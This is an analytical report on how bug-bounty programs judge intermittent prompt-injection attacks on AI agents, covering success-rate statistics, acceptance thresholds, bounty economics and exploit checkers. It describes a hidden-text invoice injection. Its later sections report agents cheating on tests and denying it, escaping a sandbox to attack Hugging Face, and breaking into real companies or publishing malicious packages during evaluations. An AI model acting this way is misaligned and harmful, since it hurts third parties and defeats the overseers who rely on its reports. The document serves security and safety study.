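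The older model may not have caused the whole difference, because the classifiers may have switched models mainly in scenarios that were easier to attack. Still, "the success rate against Fable 5.1" combines results from more than one model. If a reporter's attempts reach Opus 4.8 and the triager's don't, both can record their results honestly and still disagree.

Even professional testers can get the settings wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labeled "without thinking" had used thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it acts, because the developer's default had changed and Gray Swan's tests hadn't set the option explicitly. A bounty reporter using an ordinary customer account is even less likely to notice such a change.

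### Differences between tasks and between repeats

The same browser tests give a rough idea of how much an attack's success depends on the task and how much on luck. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A program checked whether each attempt had worked. Against Fable 5.1, all 29 successes came from ten scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have come from about 26 scenarios.

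Anthropic doesn't publish how the 29 successes were divided among the ten scenarios, but the totals limit the possibilities. If the successes were spread as evenly as possible, about 19% of the variance in outcomes was between scenarios and 81% was between attempts at the same scenario. If they were clustered as tightly as possible, with two scenarios failing on all ten attempts, about 69% was between scenarios and 31% between attempts. Both sources therefore matter, but which is larger can't be determined from the published figures.

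In a more extreme example from Anthropic's July tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent controlled a computer's screen and mouse. All of its roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where it succeeded about 7.5% of the time. Someone who tested only the other 13 would have concluded that Opus 5 was safe from this attacker. Someone who made only three attempts in the vulnerable scenario would have missed the problem about 79% of the time.

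When a report must prove an exploit, the choice of task can therefore matter as much as the number of attempts. If the triager gives the assistant a different request from the reporter's, more attempts won't correct for the difference.

### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

Anthropic's July and September cards show how much an attack success rate can change even when the model's name stays the same. Both report tests of Opus 5, with thinking on, in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each scenario. The automated attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts in July and 2.68% in September. A likely reason is that the September test included the switch to Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests. When Gray Swan used a stronger attacker, trained for longer on these scenarios, the rate reached 90.93%.

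The last figure comes from unusually favorable conditions for the attacker, and Anthropic doesn't consider it realistic. But it means a low success rate may reflect the attacker's skill as much as the agent's defenses. The person who found the invoice attack succeeded 15% of the time with her wording, but someone with better tools might exploit the same weakness 90% of the time. If a program rejected her report because of the low rate, the agent would still have the weakness.

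OpenAI found a similar gap between attackers. Its automated system, GPT-Red, found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios in an internal copy of Gray Swan's contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. Willison (2026) writes that 6,000 failed attacks on a public challenge provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

The way testers collect attacks also biases comparisons. Attacks from a contest tend to work better on the models the contestants targeted, so Anthropic has stopped reporting benchmark results for those models. Anthropic also tests its own models without their protections against prompt injection, while other companies' models may have such protections, so the gap between Claude and its rivals on this benchmark may be larger than it appears. Dziemian and colleagues add that contestants spread their effort unevenly and that a few skilled people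 had a large influence, so they advise against treating the rates as measures of real-world security.

### How many known attacks would pass a 50% rule

The published figures from these tests aren't enough to count how many successful attacks would work at least half the time. Dziemian and colleagues come closest, but they re-ran each attack only once, which gives only an average success rate across attacks. An average of 50% could mean that every attack works exactly half the time and passes the rule. It could also mean that half the attacks always work and the rest never work again, or that nearly all of them work 49% of the time and fail the rule.

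Anthropic's browser tests give a partial answer because they include ten attempts per scenario. The next table shows results with thinking on and prompt injection safeguards off. The first row comes from the June card, the last from the September card, and the others from July. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Scenarios with at least one success | Average successes per ten attempts in those scenarios | Scenarios that could have had five or more |
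|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 of 129 | 6.7 | 44 to 98 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 5.4 | 17 to 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 5.0 | 14 to 81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 4.3 | 1 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 110 | 2.9 | 0 to 4 |

The attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 12 times across nine scenarios, so none of the nine can have reached five successes in ten. A rule requiring a 50% success rate would have excluded every weakness the test found in that model, and at least six out of ten in Fable 5.1.

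These figures count scenarios and may not count distinct attacks, because the cards don't make clear whether the testers used the same text on all ten attempts. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate. An attack that works 40% of the time will succeed at least five times in ten attempts about 37% of the time. The finished product also has further defenses. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack in these tests succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

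In this table, attacks that succeed against the more robust models also tend to be less repeatable. The contest re-runs didn't show that pattern, perhaps because contestants had refined their attacks against the same models, while the attacks on Fable 5.1 came from tests of an older model. Trying each attack ten times also reveals weak attacks that a single attempt would usually miss. If the pattern holds for attacks that outsiders report, a fixed 50% threshold will exclude a growing share of real weaknesses as agents improve.

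Outsiders could begin to measure how often the same attack succeeds again. Gray Swan has released its test environment and 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Re-running each attack 20 times would take 1,900 attempts and show roughly how many of the 95 work at least half the time. None of these attacks carried over to a closed model, so the result would be weak evidence about the agents that most bounty programs cover.

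## What a reproducibility threshold keeps and discards

Staff at a program with a 50% threshold estimate an attack's success rate from a few attempts, so whether it passes depends partly on luck. An attack that works 45% of the time may pass, and one that works 55% of the time may fail.

### The chance of passing

Suppose staff make ten fresh attempts and accept a report if at least five succeed. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly d successes:

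P(d) = 10! / (d! × (10 − d)!) × p^d × (1 − p)^(10 − d)

The fraction counts the orders in which d successes can occur, and the rest of the formula is the chance of any one order. Five successes can occur in 252 orders. For an attack with an 8% success rate, each order has a chance of about 2 in a million, so the chance of exactly five successes is about 0.0005. Adding the chances of six to ten successes gives 0.0006, so about one such report in 1,700 would pass.

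Manufacturers use the same formula to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the example of testing 52 items from a large batch and accepting the batch if no more than three are defective. A batch with 2% defects passes 98% of the time, and one with 12% defects passes about 12% of the time.

The next table applies the formula to three versions of a 50% rule. The last column shows how an attacker would do with ten attempts.

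| True success rate | Passes if 1 of 2 must work | Passes if 5 of 10 must work | Passes if 50 of 100 must work | Attacker succeeds at least once in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | 0.06% | Almost never | 57% |
| 15% | 28% | 1% | Almost never | 80% |
| 30% | 51% | 15% | Almost never | 97% |
| 40% | 64% | 37% | 3% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 54% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 84% | 83% | 98% | Almost always |
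| 70% | 91% | 95% | Almost always | Almost always |

Against the same targets, an attack that works 50% of the time does about six times as much harm as one that works 8% of the time, but it is about a thousand times as likely to pass the ten-attempt test. Pan warns in *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* that a rule like this would "exclude most of the real findings". The warning is right if most real flaws have success rates well below 50%, but the contest results don't show how many do.

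An attack that works exactly half the time satisfies the rule, but the ten-attempt test rejects it 38% of the time. The attack is as likely to succeed fewer than five times as more than five. It passes more often than it fails only because exactly five successes, which happens about a quarter of the time, counts as a pass. With 100 attempts, an exactly even split is rarer, so the chance of passing drops from 62% to 54%. The extra attempts make the test more accurate for attacks further from the threshold, such as one that works 40% of the time, but not for an attack exactly at the threshold.

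Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, warns military testers about this problem. With a single cutoff, the risk of wrongly accepting a borderline case and the risk of wrongly rejecting it add up to 100%, so reducing one increases the other. In one of his examples, a system may fail no more than 10% of the time, and to get strong evidence of this from 50 trials, the testers allow only one failure. A system that fails 5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass that test only 28% of the time.

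Truett recommends choosing two levels, one that should pass and one that should fail, and accepting some uncertainty between them. For example, a bounty program that wants a 15% attack to usually pass and a 2% attack to usually fail could make 25 attempts and require at least two successes. The 15% attack would then pass 91% of the time and the 2% attack 9% of the time, so the invoice attack would probably pass.

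Staff wouldn't always need all 25 attempts. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes sequential plans, in which testers decide after each trial whether to accept, reject or continue. If staff stopped at the second success, the 15% attack would take about 13 attempts on average, and one that always worked would take two. A false report would still take all 25, so a program whose reports are mostly false would save less.

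### What an attacker needs

An attacker who makes k attempts, each with probability p of success, gets nothing only if all of them fail, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an attack that works 8% of the time, ten attempts give a 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%, chance of at least one success. Staff who made the same ten attempts to reproduce the attack would almost certainly reject the report.

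This is the difference between pass@k and pass^k, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats as answers to separate questions. Pass@k matters for an attacker who can retry, since one success is enough, while pass^k matters for a program that requires an exploit to work every time. A 50% rule falls between them.

Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" because one successful theft is enough. By the formula, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of getting past such a filter. Whether that is a real danger depends on whether anyone would notice the earlier failed attempts.

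Attackers can also revise an attack that fails. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, while revised ones succeeded on 31% to 95%, depending on the model.

A threshold has another blind spot because it judges each attack separately. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish the share of prompts that cause bad behavior more often than some cutoff from the chance that at least one of many prompts causes it. If the prompts have success rates p1, p2 and so on up to pn, the second quantity is:

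1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

An attacker's overall chance of success can be high even when no single prompt meets the reproducibility threshold. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 different injections that each independently work 1% of the time. None would meet a 50% threshold, but if the attacker tried each one once, about ten would succeed. The chance that all of them would fail is less than 1 in 10,000.

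Low success rates can also help a company predict its future risk. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to cause bad behavior, including prompts that usually failed. In most experiments, they calculated this from the probabilities the model gave to particular harmful answers or keywords, which avoided sampling many answers to each prompt. They then used the highest rates in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest rates in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They tested older models, mostly with questions about dangerous substances, so the method may do worse on agents. But a company that discards every report with a success rate below 50% loses data that such a forecast could use.

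### From success rates to harm

A success rate describes what happens once an agent has read the hostile text. To estimate how many agents an attacker will hijack, a program also needs to know how often agents read it:

expected hijackings = tasks × share of tasks that meet the hostile text × success rate

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and read the attacker's text in 100 of them. With an 8% success rate, the attacker hijacks an average of eight tasks a day. Multiplying that number by the average loss per hijacking gives the expected daily harm.

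An attack's success rate applies only to calls where the attacker's text is present, but people often multiply it by all of an agent's tasks. Pan, for example, imagines an agent that makes a million tool calls a day and calculates that an attack with an 8% success rate would cause 80,000 unauthorized transfers. If the attacker's text were present for only 100 of those calls, that estimate would be too high by a factor of 10,000.

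An average of eight hijackings a day could still be serious. If the 100 exposures are independent, a day with no hijacking would come only about once in 4,000 days. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same kind of correction when it estimates the risk from a stream of prompts in which only some are hostile.

Exposure to prompt injection on the open web seems to be low. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The 13 models it tested on such text followed the injections at most 8% of the time. An agent that opened pages at random would therefore follow an injection less than once per million pages.

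Agents don't open pages at random, however, and the search could find only injections that used familiar phrases. Many of the instructions it found were not meant to steal from anyone. Some, for example, came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems from using their content. In a separate scan of archived web pages, Google found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and those were crude. But the number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

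These figures are of little use for judging the invoice attack, because its attacker chooses who gets the email. If the assistant summarizes every inbox, nearly every email sent leads to an exposure. Exposure can therefore differ between two flaws by a factor of many thousands, while success rates between 1% and 100% can differ by a factor of at most 100. A threshold based only on success rate leaves out exposure, which may be the larger difference.

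### When an attack works only for some users

The calculations so far assume that an attack has the same chance of success every time. But an average success rate of 30% could mean that the attack works 30% of the time on every account, or that it always works on 30% of accounts and never on the rest. The second could happen if the attack depended on a setting that only some customers had turned on.

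| | Works 30% of the time on every account | Always works on 30% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts on one account | Usually one to five successes | Ten successes or none |
| Chance of at least five successes on one account | 15% | 30% |
| Chance of no successes on one account | 3% | 70% |
| Chance of at least one success with one attempt on each of ten accounts | 97% | 97% |
| Accounts hijacked out of 10,000, one attempt each | About 3,000 | About 3,000 |
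| Accounts hijacked out of 10,000, ten attempts each | About 9,700 | About 3,000 |

In the second case, a reporter may have found the attack because her account was vulnerable. She succeeds in all ten attempts and honestly reports a 100% success rate. A triager with a randomly chosen account has a 70% chance of seeing ten failures and may conclude that she made the attack up. If his account is vulnerable, he'll see ten successes and may overestimate the danger to everyone else.

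Trying the attack once on each of ten accounts gives a much better estimate of the average, but staff need to repeat it on the same accounts to distinguish the two cases. If they tried it twice on each of ten accounts, the two results for each account would always match in the second case. In the first case, they would differ on about four accounts, with only a 0.4% chance of matching on all ten.

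Agents' results on ordinary tasks fall between these extremes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results from running Anthropic's Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. Sonnet passed 19.3% of the runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those every time. If every task had been equally hard, it should have passed about 57 at least once and almost certainly none every time. So most of the variation was between tasks, although results also varied between runs on half of the tasks it ever passed. Attacks may follow a different pattern, but these results are a good reason not to assume that one average success rate applies to every attack.

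Retrying also gains an attacker less when success rates vary across targets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that for any single problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average across problems of unequal difficulty can fall much more slowly, because the easy ones are solved early and the hard ones remain. An attack with an 8% chance of working on any account succeeds at least once in ten attempts 57% of the time. If it instead always works on 8% of accounts and never on the others, ten attempts on one account are no better than one. The attacker would then do better to try other accounts, so a program can't judge the danger without knowing how easy it is to switch.

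### Which flaws are worth a researcher's time

A researcher who lives on bounties may care more about her hourly pay than about any one report. Her expected hourly pay is the reward times the chance of acceptance, divided by the hours of work. The figures below are invented.

| | Reliable flaw | Intermittent flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if accepted | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of acceptance | 90% | 15% |
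| Hours of work | 10 | 40 |
| Expected pay per hour | $180 | About $19 |

The program values the intermittent flaw more but pays the researcher about a tenth as much per hour for it. The threshold is only partly responsible. Even if acceptance were certain, the intermittent flaw would pay $125 an hour, still less than the other flaw's $180. But if she spends half of the 40 hours trying to make the attack reliable enough to pass, then without the threshold she could skip that work and earn $250 an hour, making the intermittent flaw the better choice.

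This calculation assumes the researcher can already find the flaw. The model in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) gives each bug a prize and a chance that a searcher will find it, and people use both to decide whether to search. Intermittent flaws are also less likely to be found, since a single test of an attack that works 15% of the time misses it 85% of the time. But searchers may face less competition for them, which helps because only the first person to report a bug gets the reward, as *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) notes.

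*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a race between researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaws. In the model, a researcher's effort rises with the reward and falls with the difficulty of the search and the number of competitors. Experts stop looking for minor flaws entirely when severe ones offer a better expected payoff for their effort. The model doesn't cover intermittent flaws, but the same reasoning suggests that experts could stop looking for those too if they paid moderately less. In practice the effect is probably weaker, because people also come across flaws by accident.

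*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) contains the closest published model of a proof requirement. It extends the model by Gal-Or and colleagues with a cost of taking part, such as the time needed to build a proof of concept, and a cost to the company of processing reports. Only researchers bear the cost of taking part, because attackers never submit anything. When that cost rises, some researchers leave and attackers face less competition. In the main example, the number of experts falls from about 26 to 9. The company then loses more to breaches but spends less on triage and bounties.

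The company gains overall only if its triage burden is above a break-even point, which is higher for companies that would suffer more from a breach. Oyama and colleagues also show why a company might not notice that researchers as a group are finding less. The remaining researchers have fewer rivals, so each one's chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The model includes no false reports, although keeping those out is the main purpose of a proof requirement, so it probably understates the requirement's benefit. It also assumes a fixed bounty. In the main example, a company that adjusted its bounty would gain nothing from the extra cost, because it could reduce the number of researchers by paying less. And because the model treats all severe flaws alike, it can't show whether the requirement has a worse effect on intermittent ones. But Oyama and colleagues count the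 risk of wrongful rejection as a cost of taking part, and that risk is much higher for someone who finds an intermittent flaw.

They also give companies a test. A requirement certainly helped if it saved more than the cost of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports it lost, since attackers can exploit at most all of the lost flaws. In the earlier invented example, a requirement lost three real reports and saved 73 hours, worth $7,300 at $100 an hour. If all three flaws were severe, and leaving aside any saved bounties, the requirement passes only if a breach costs less than about $2,400. Failing the test doesn't prove that the requirement did harm, because attackers might never find those flaws.

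Google's bounty data give some evidence that researchers shift their effort toward better pay. After Google raised rewards in 2024, Wang and colleagues found that reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the mix of bugs shifted away from a middle tier. But they think most participants are "incidental" researchers, who come across bugs while using Google's products and hardly respond to higher rewards. The hourly calculation fits these people poorly. They still need enough pay to cover the time spent reproducing and documenting a bug, so a proof requirement that added many hours could stop them from reporting as well.

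### When frequent failures should come first

A company can't fix everything at once, and a threshold can be a reasonable way to set priorities. Suppose one attack succeeds 50% of the time and another 8%. If both reach the same number of targets, get one attempt per target, and do the same harm each time they work, their expected harm is proportional to their success rates. The company should then fix the 50% attack first, unless it is much harder to fix.

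Success rates also matter when failed attempts expose the attacker. Suppose the company notices a failed attempt with probability c and then blocks the attacker for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of succeeding first is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

If the company notices every failure, the chance that an attacker succeeds before being noticed is the attack's success rate, 50% for one attack and 8% for the other. If it notices half of the failures, the chances are 67% and 15%. If it notices one failure in a hundred, they are 99% and 90%, and the less reliable attack is almost as dangerous as the reliable one. So a reproducibility threshold makes more sense for a company that monitors its agents well.

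Google writes that attackers generally weigh costs against benefits, and that in the past even hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. This may help explain why Google found so few serious attacks. But it expects this to change, because agents have become more capable and attackers can use AI to automate their own work. As each attempt takes less effort, a low success rate discourages attackers less.

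The invoice attack meets some of these conditions. Each stolen invoice might do about the same harm, and the attacker might send each customer only one email. But a failed attempt produces an ordinary summary, and the customer can't see the white text, so the company may never notice the attack unless it scans incoming mail. The attacker could then send another email the next day.

Even when all the conditions hold, they justify only fixing the more frequent failure first, not rejecting the other report. A fixed 50% threshold doesn't depend on how many flaws the company has time to fix. If its engineers can fix ten a month and only six reports pass, they could also work on some that fell short. Together, seven attacks that each work 8% of the time also do more expected harm than one attack that works 50% of the time and has the same reach. If the seven share a cause, one repair might stop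 them all.

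## Which agent failures an automatic check can confirm

Staff can measure a success rate only if they can tell whether each attempt succeeded. For the invoice attack, they can check where the email went. An agent that cuts corners or misjudges what it is allowed to do is harder to detect. Even if it fails this way in most of its runs, a reporter may be unable to prove it because nobody has a checker for that failure.

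### What a checker needs

The easiest failures to confirm are those that leave a change a program can check for. To test the invoice attack, staff could put a fake invoice containing a random number in a test account, send the hostile email, ask the assistant to summarize the inbox, and then search an outside mailbox for the number. If the number is there, the assistant leaked the invoice, whatever it told the user. A few runs without the hostile email would help show that the email caused the leak.

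Other failures lie in what the agent writes. Suppose the assistant forwards the invoice and then leaves this out of its summary. The outbox shows the theft, but someone has to read the summary to decide whether it misled the user, and testers often give this job to another AI model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to catch coding agents that cheat on programming problems: extra tests hidden from the agent, an AI judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests improved detection only slightly. Unclear cases are a bigger problem for a bounty program, because a reporter and a triager are more likely to disagree about them.

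Some weaknesses show up only when someone compares many runs. Anthropic took the record of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 was attacking systems it had no permission to touch, inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in its task, and let the model continue. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the record. It stopped only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. A single run in which the model continues doesn't reveal this weakness, because the model might have ignored the reminder wherever it appeared.

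Failures are hardest to check when the check depends on what the agent should have done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse, and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A program can easily confirm that the file is gone, but deleting files is also the normal way to free up space. To count this deletion as a failure, the checker must also establish that the other team still needed the file, and perhaps that the agent could have found this out. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as essentially the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?", which a program can answer only after someone has settled what the right thing is.

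### How automated finders confirm an exploit

In ordinary software, researchers have largely automated the check for a changed state. XBOW, a company whose AI agents look for flaws in websites, uses separate programs called validators to confirm what the agents report. For cross-site scripting, a validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the attacker's script runs.

*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks for eight effects on the victim's side, such as a stolen file, an altered database record or a bypassed login. Before the attack, a checking program plants random secrets in the target. An agent that claims to have read a protected file must return the secret from that file. An agent that claims to run code on the target must make the target connect to a listener that the agent's own machine can't reach, so the agent can't fake the connection.

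This separation is important because exploit scripts can misreport whether they succeeded. In an example that Oke and colleagues print, the script reports success unless the server's reply contains one particular error message, so even a blank page would count as a success. The listener, by contrast, records nothing unless the target connects to it.

Strict checking leaves many real flaws unproved. Given public descriptions of 25 known flaws, ULYSSES confirmed 10, including 4 that previously had no working exploit. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave their system the type and location of 40 critical web application flaws, and it confirmed 12 within five attempts. They recommend that a person still review reports the system can't confirm.

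A checker can give credit for partial progress instead of giving a single verdict. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides attacks on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, into 16 steps in five tiers. The table shows how its grader checks each tier, alongside a suggested counterpart for the invoice attack.

| Tier | How the grader checks it | Counterpart for the invoice attack |
|---|---|---|
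| Reach the faulty code | Records which lines of code ran | The assistant reads the hostile email |
| Trigger the bug | Mainly compares the vulnerable and repaired versions | The assistant looks for an invoice, though the user asked only for a summary |
| Control memory inside V8's protected area | Makes the exploit read or write random values there | The assistant attaches the invoice to a draft |
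| Control memory outside that area | Hides a random secret there for the exploit to read | The assistant addresses the draft to the attacker |
| Take over the program | Tests whether the attacker can redirect it and run code | The invoice reaches the attacker's mailbox |

If an assistant often drafts the theft but rarely completes it, a graded check would reveal the drafts, while a rule that counts only completed thefts would make the assistant look nearly safe. A company would want to know about the drafts because a small change to the model might lead it to send them.

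Lee and Brumley's grader also lets an exploit that has demonstrated a step keep the credit for the rest of the session, even if a later version fails. This suits a test of what an attacker could achieve. A 50% rule instead counts each failure against the report.

### What carries over to agents

Planted secrets, separate listeners and graded steps should all work for agents that handle email, files or payments. Comparing a vulnerable version with a repaired one works less well when an attack succeeds only some of the time. Lee and Brumley also fixed the version of every piece of software in their tests, which a bounty reporter can't do with a hosted model.

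Most harmful actions by agents would be legitimate if the user had asked for them. A web server should never give a stranger its password file, so if it does, it has a flaw. But an email assistant is supposed to read invoices and send emails. If it sends an invoice to an outside address, the record in the outbox is the same whether or not the user asked for that. A checker for agents therefore has to compare each action with what the user asked for, which ordinary requests often leave unclear.

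### What a search finds when a checker guides it

A checker can also influence what an automated system looks for. After each round, ULYSSES plans the next one by reviewing which of its eight effects it has proved and which remain. It sorts candidates into exploitable, vulnerable but not exploitable, and harmless, and keeps only the exploitable ones in its final report. A flaw that only made a website very slow would not count, because slowness is not one of the eight effects.

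Lee and Brumley's results show how the choice of check can favor some types of flaw. They gave AI models 41 known V8 bugs and the fix for each. The publicly available models reached the faulty code in nearly every case. They caused crashes most often with one type of bug in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser, and rarely with bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler. A program that accepted crashes as proof would have received many reports of the WebAssembly bugs and few of the compiler bugs, although both were real.

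This bias mostly disappeared with a stronger model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, ran its own code on the target for 18 of the 41 bugs, and the type of bug no longer predicted much. Better tools may therefore remove some of the bias in ordinary software. They would help less with an agent's bad judgment, because often nobody has defined what would count as success.

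### Passing the check without finding a flaw

An agent that works toward a success signal may produce it without doing the task. NIST describes tests on 40 hacking exercises that require the agent to capture a flag. In three instances, GPT-5 solved the exercise by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and another OpenAI model, o3, did so once. The flags were correct, so a checker that only compared text would have passed them.

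Asking the agent how it got the answer is not a reliable safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Agents have also targeted the scoring. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Two months earlier, Lee and Brumley had criticized ExploitGym for relying on an AI judge, which they consider biased and inaccurate at grading exploits.

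Bounty programs now face a similar risk, because so many reporters use AI to build their demonstrations. A reporter may in good faith submit a demonstration that passes the check without proving a flaw, as when *CVE-Factory* demonstrated flaws on mock software it had built. Before announcing a reward, a program could use coding agents to search its checker for ways to pass without proving a flaw. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a similar system to find ways to score on tests of AI agents without doing the task. They first studied past cases of cheating on such tests and found eight recurring weaknesses in the tests.

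### Gray Swan's cheating tracker

Agents also cheat on ordinary work, even when no attacker is involved. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The deletion from the shared build cache is one example.

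GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the few models that cheated least is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be chance.

As with attacks, an average can hide a very reproducible failure. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score only 4%. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help reveal such cases.

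Even at a rate of 62.8%, cheating would be hard for a user to prove to a bounty program. Gray Swan can count it because its researchers built the scenarios and knew which shortcuts were off limits. It keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. A user whose agent deletes a colleague's file has no scenario with rules set in advance, and the company might reply that the request was ambiguous.

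A program that looked only for prompt injection could also give a misleading picture of which agents are safe. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, although Google's models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states the usual reason for caring about minor cheating in its title. Anthropic has some evidence for this. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. This shows that learned cheating can lead to something much worse, though a model that learns to cheat by accident may behave differently.

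### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that each model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a flag. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

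In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

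Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. No outsider had reported them, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. The first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and no others of similar severity.

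Working out what had gone wrong took longer. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. It changed its view in September, after showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly recognized the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

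Anthropic also restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. When given stronger signs that the target was real, the model said it was real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still took the harmful path in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only a direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

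In July, Anthropic cited a run in which the research model stopped as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better. Replaying that run would have shown the model stopping every time, but when Anthropic restarted the model from the same point many times, it backed off in only about 5.5% of runs.

### Could an outsider have proved them?

An outsider could have proved part of what happened. The malicious package was public for almost an hour, and the security company could presumably have found the intruder in its logs. This would be good evidence of a break-in, but not necessarily of Claude's responsibility for it. Anthropic and its testing partner had the transcripts that showed Claude was responsible.

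Reproducing the attack would have been much harder. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and repeating one against real companies would be a crime. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's public products have. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its newer public models would have triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of these exercises. The research model wasn't available to outsiders.

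A simulation avoids some of these obstacles. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and a version of its testing tool, Petri. In its own simulations of such exercises, with 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Only the Mythos 5 failure would have qualified under a rule requiring failure in 50% of runs. These rates probably overstate how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use, because the tool tries to provoke bad conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test, where UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

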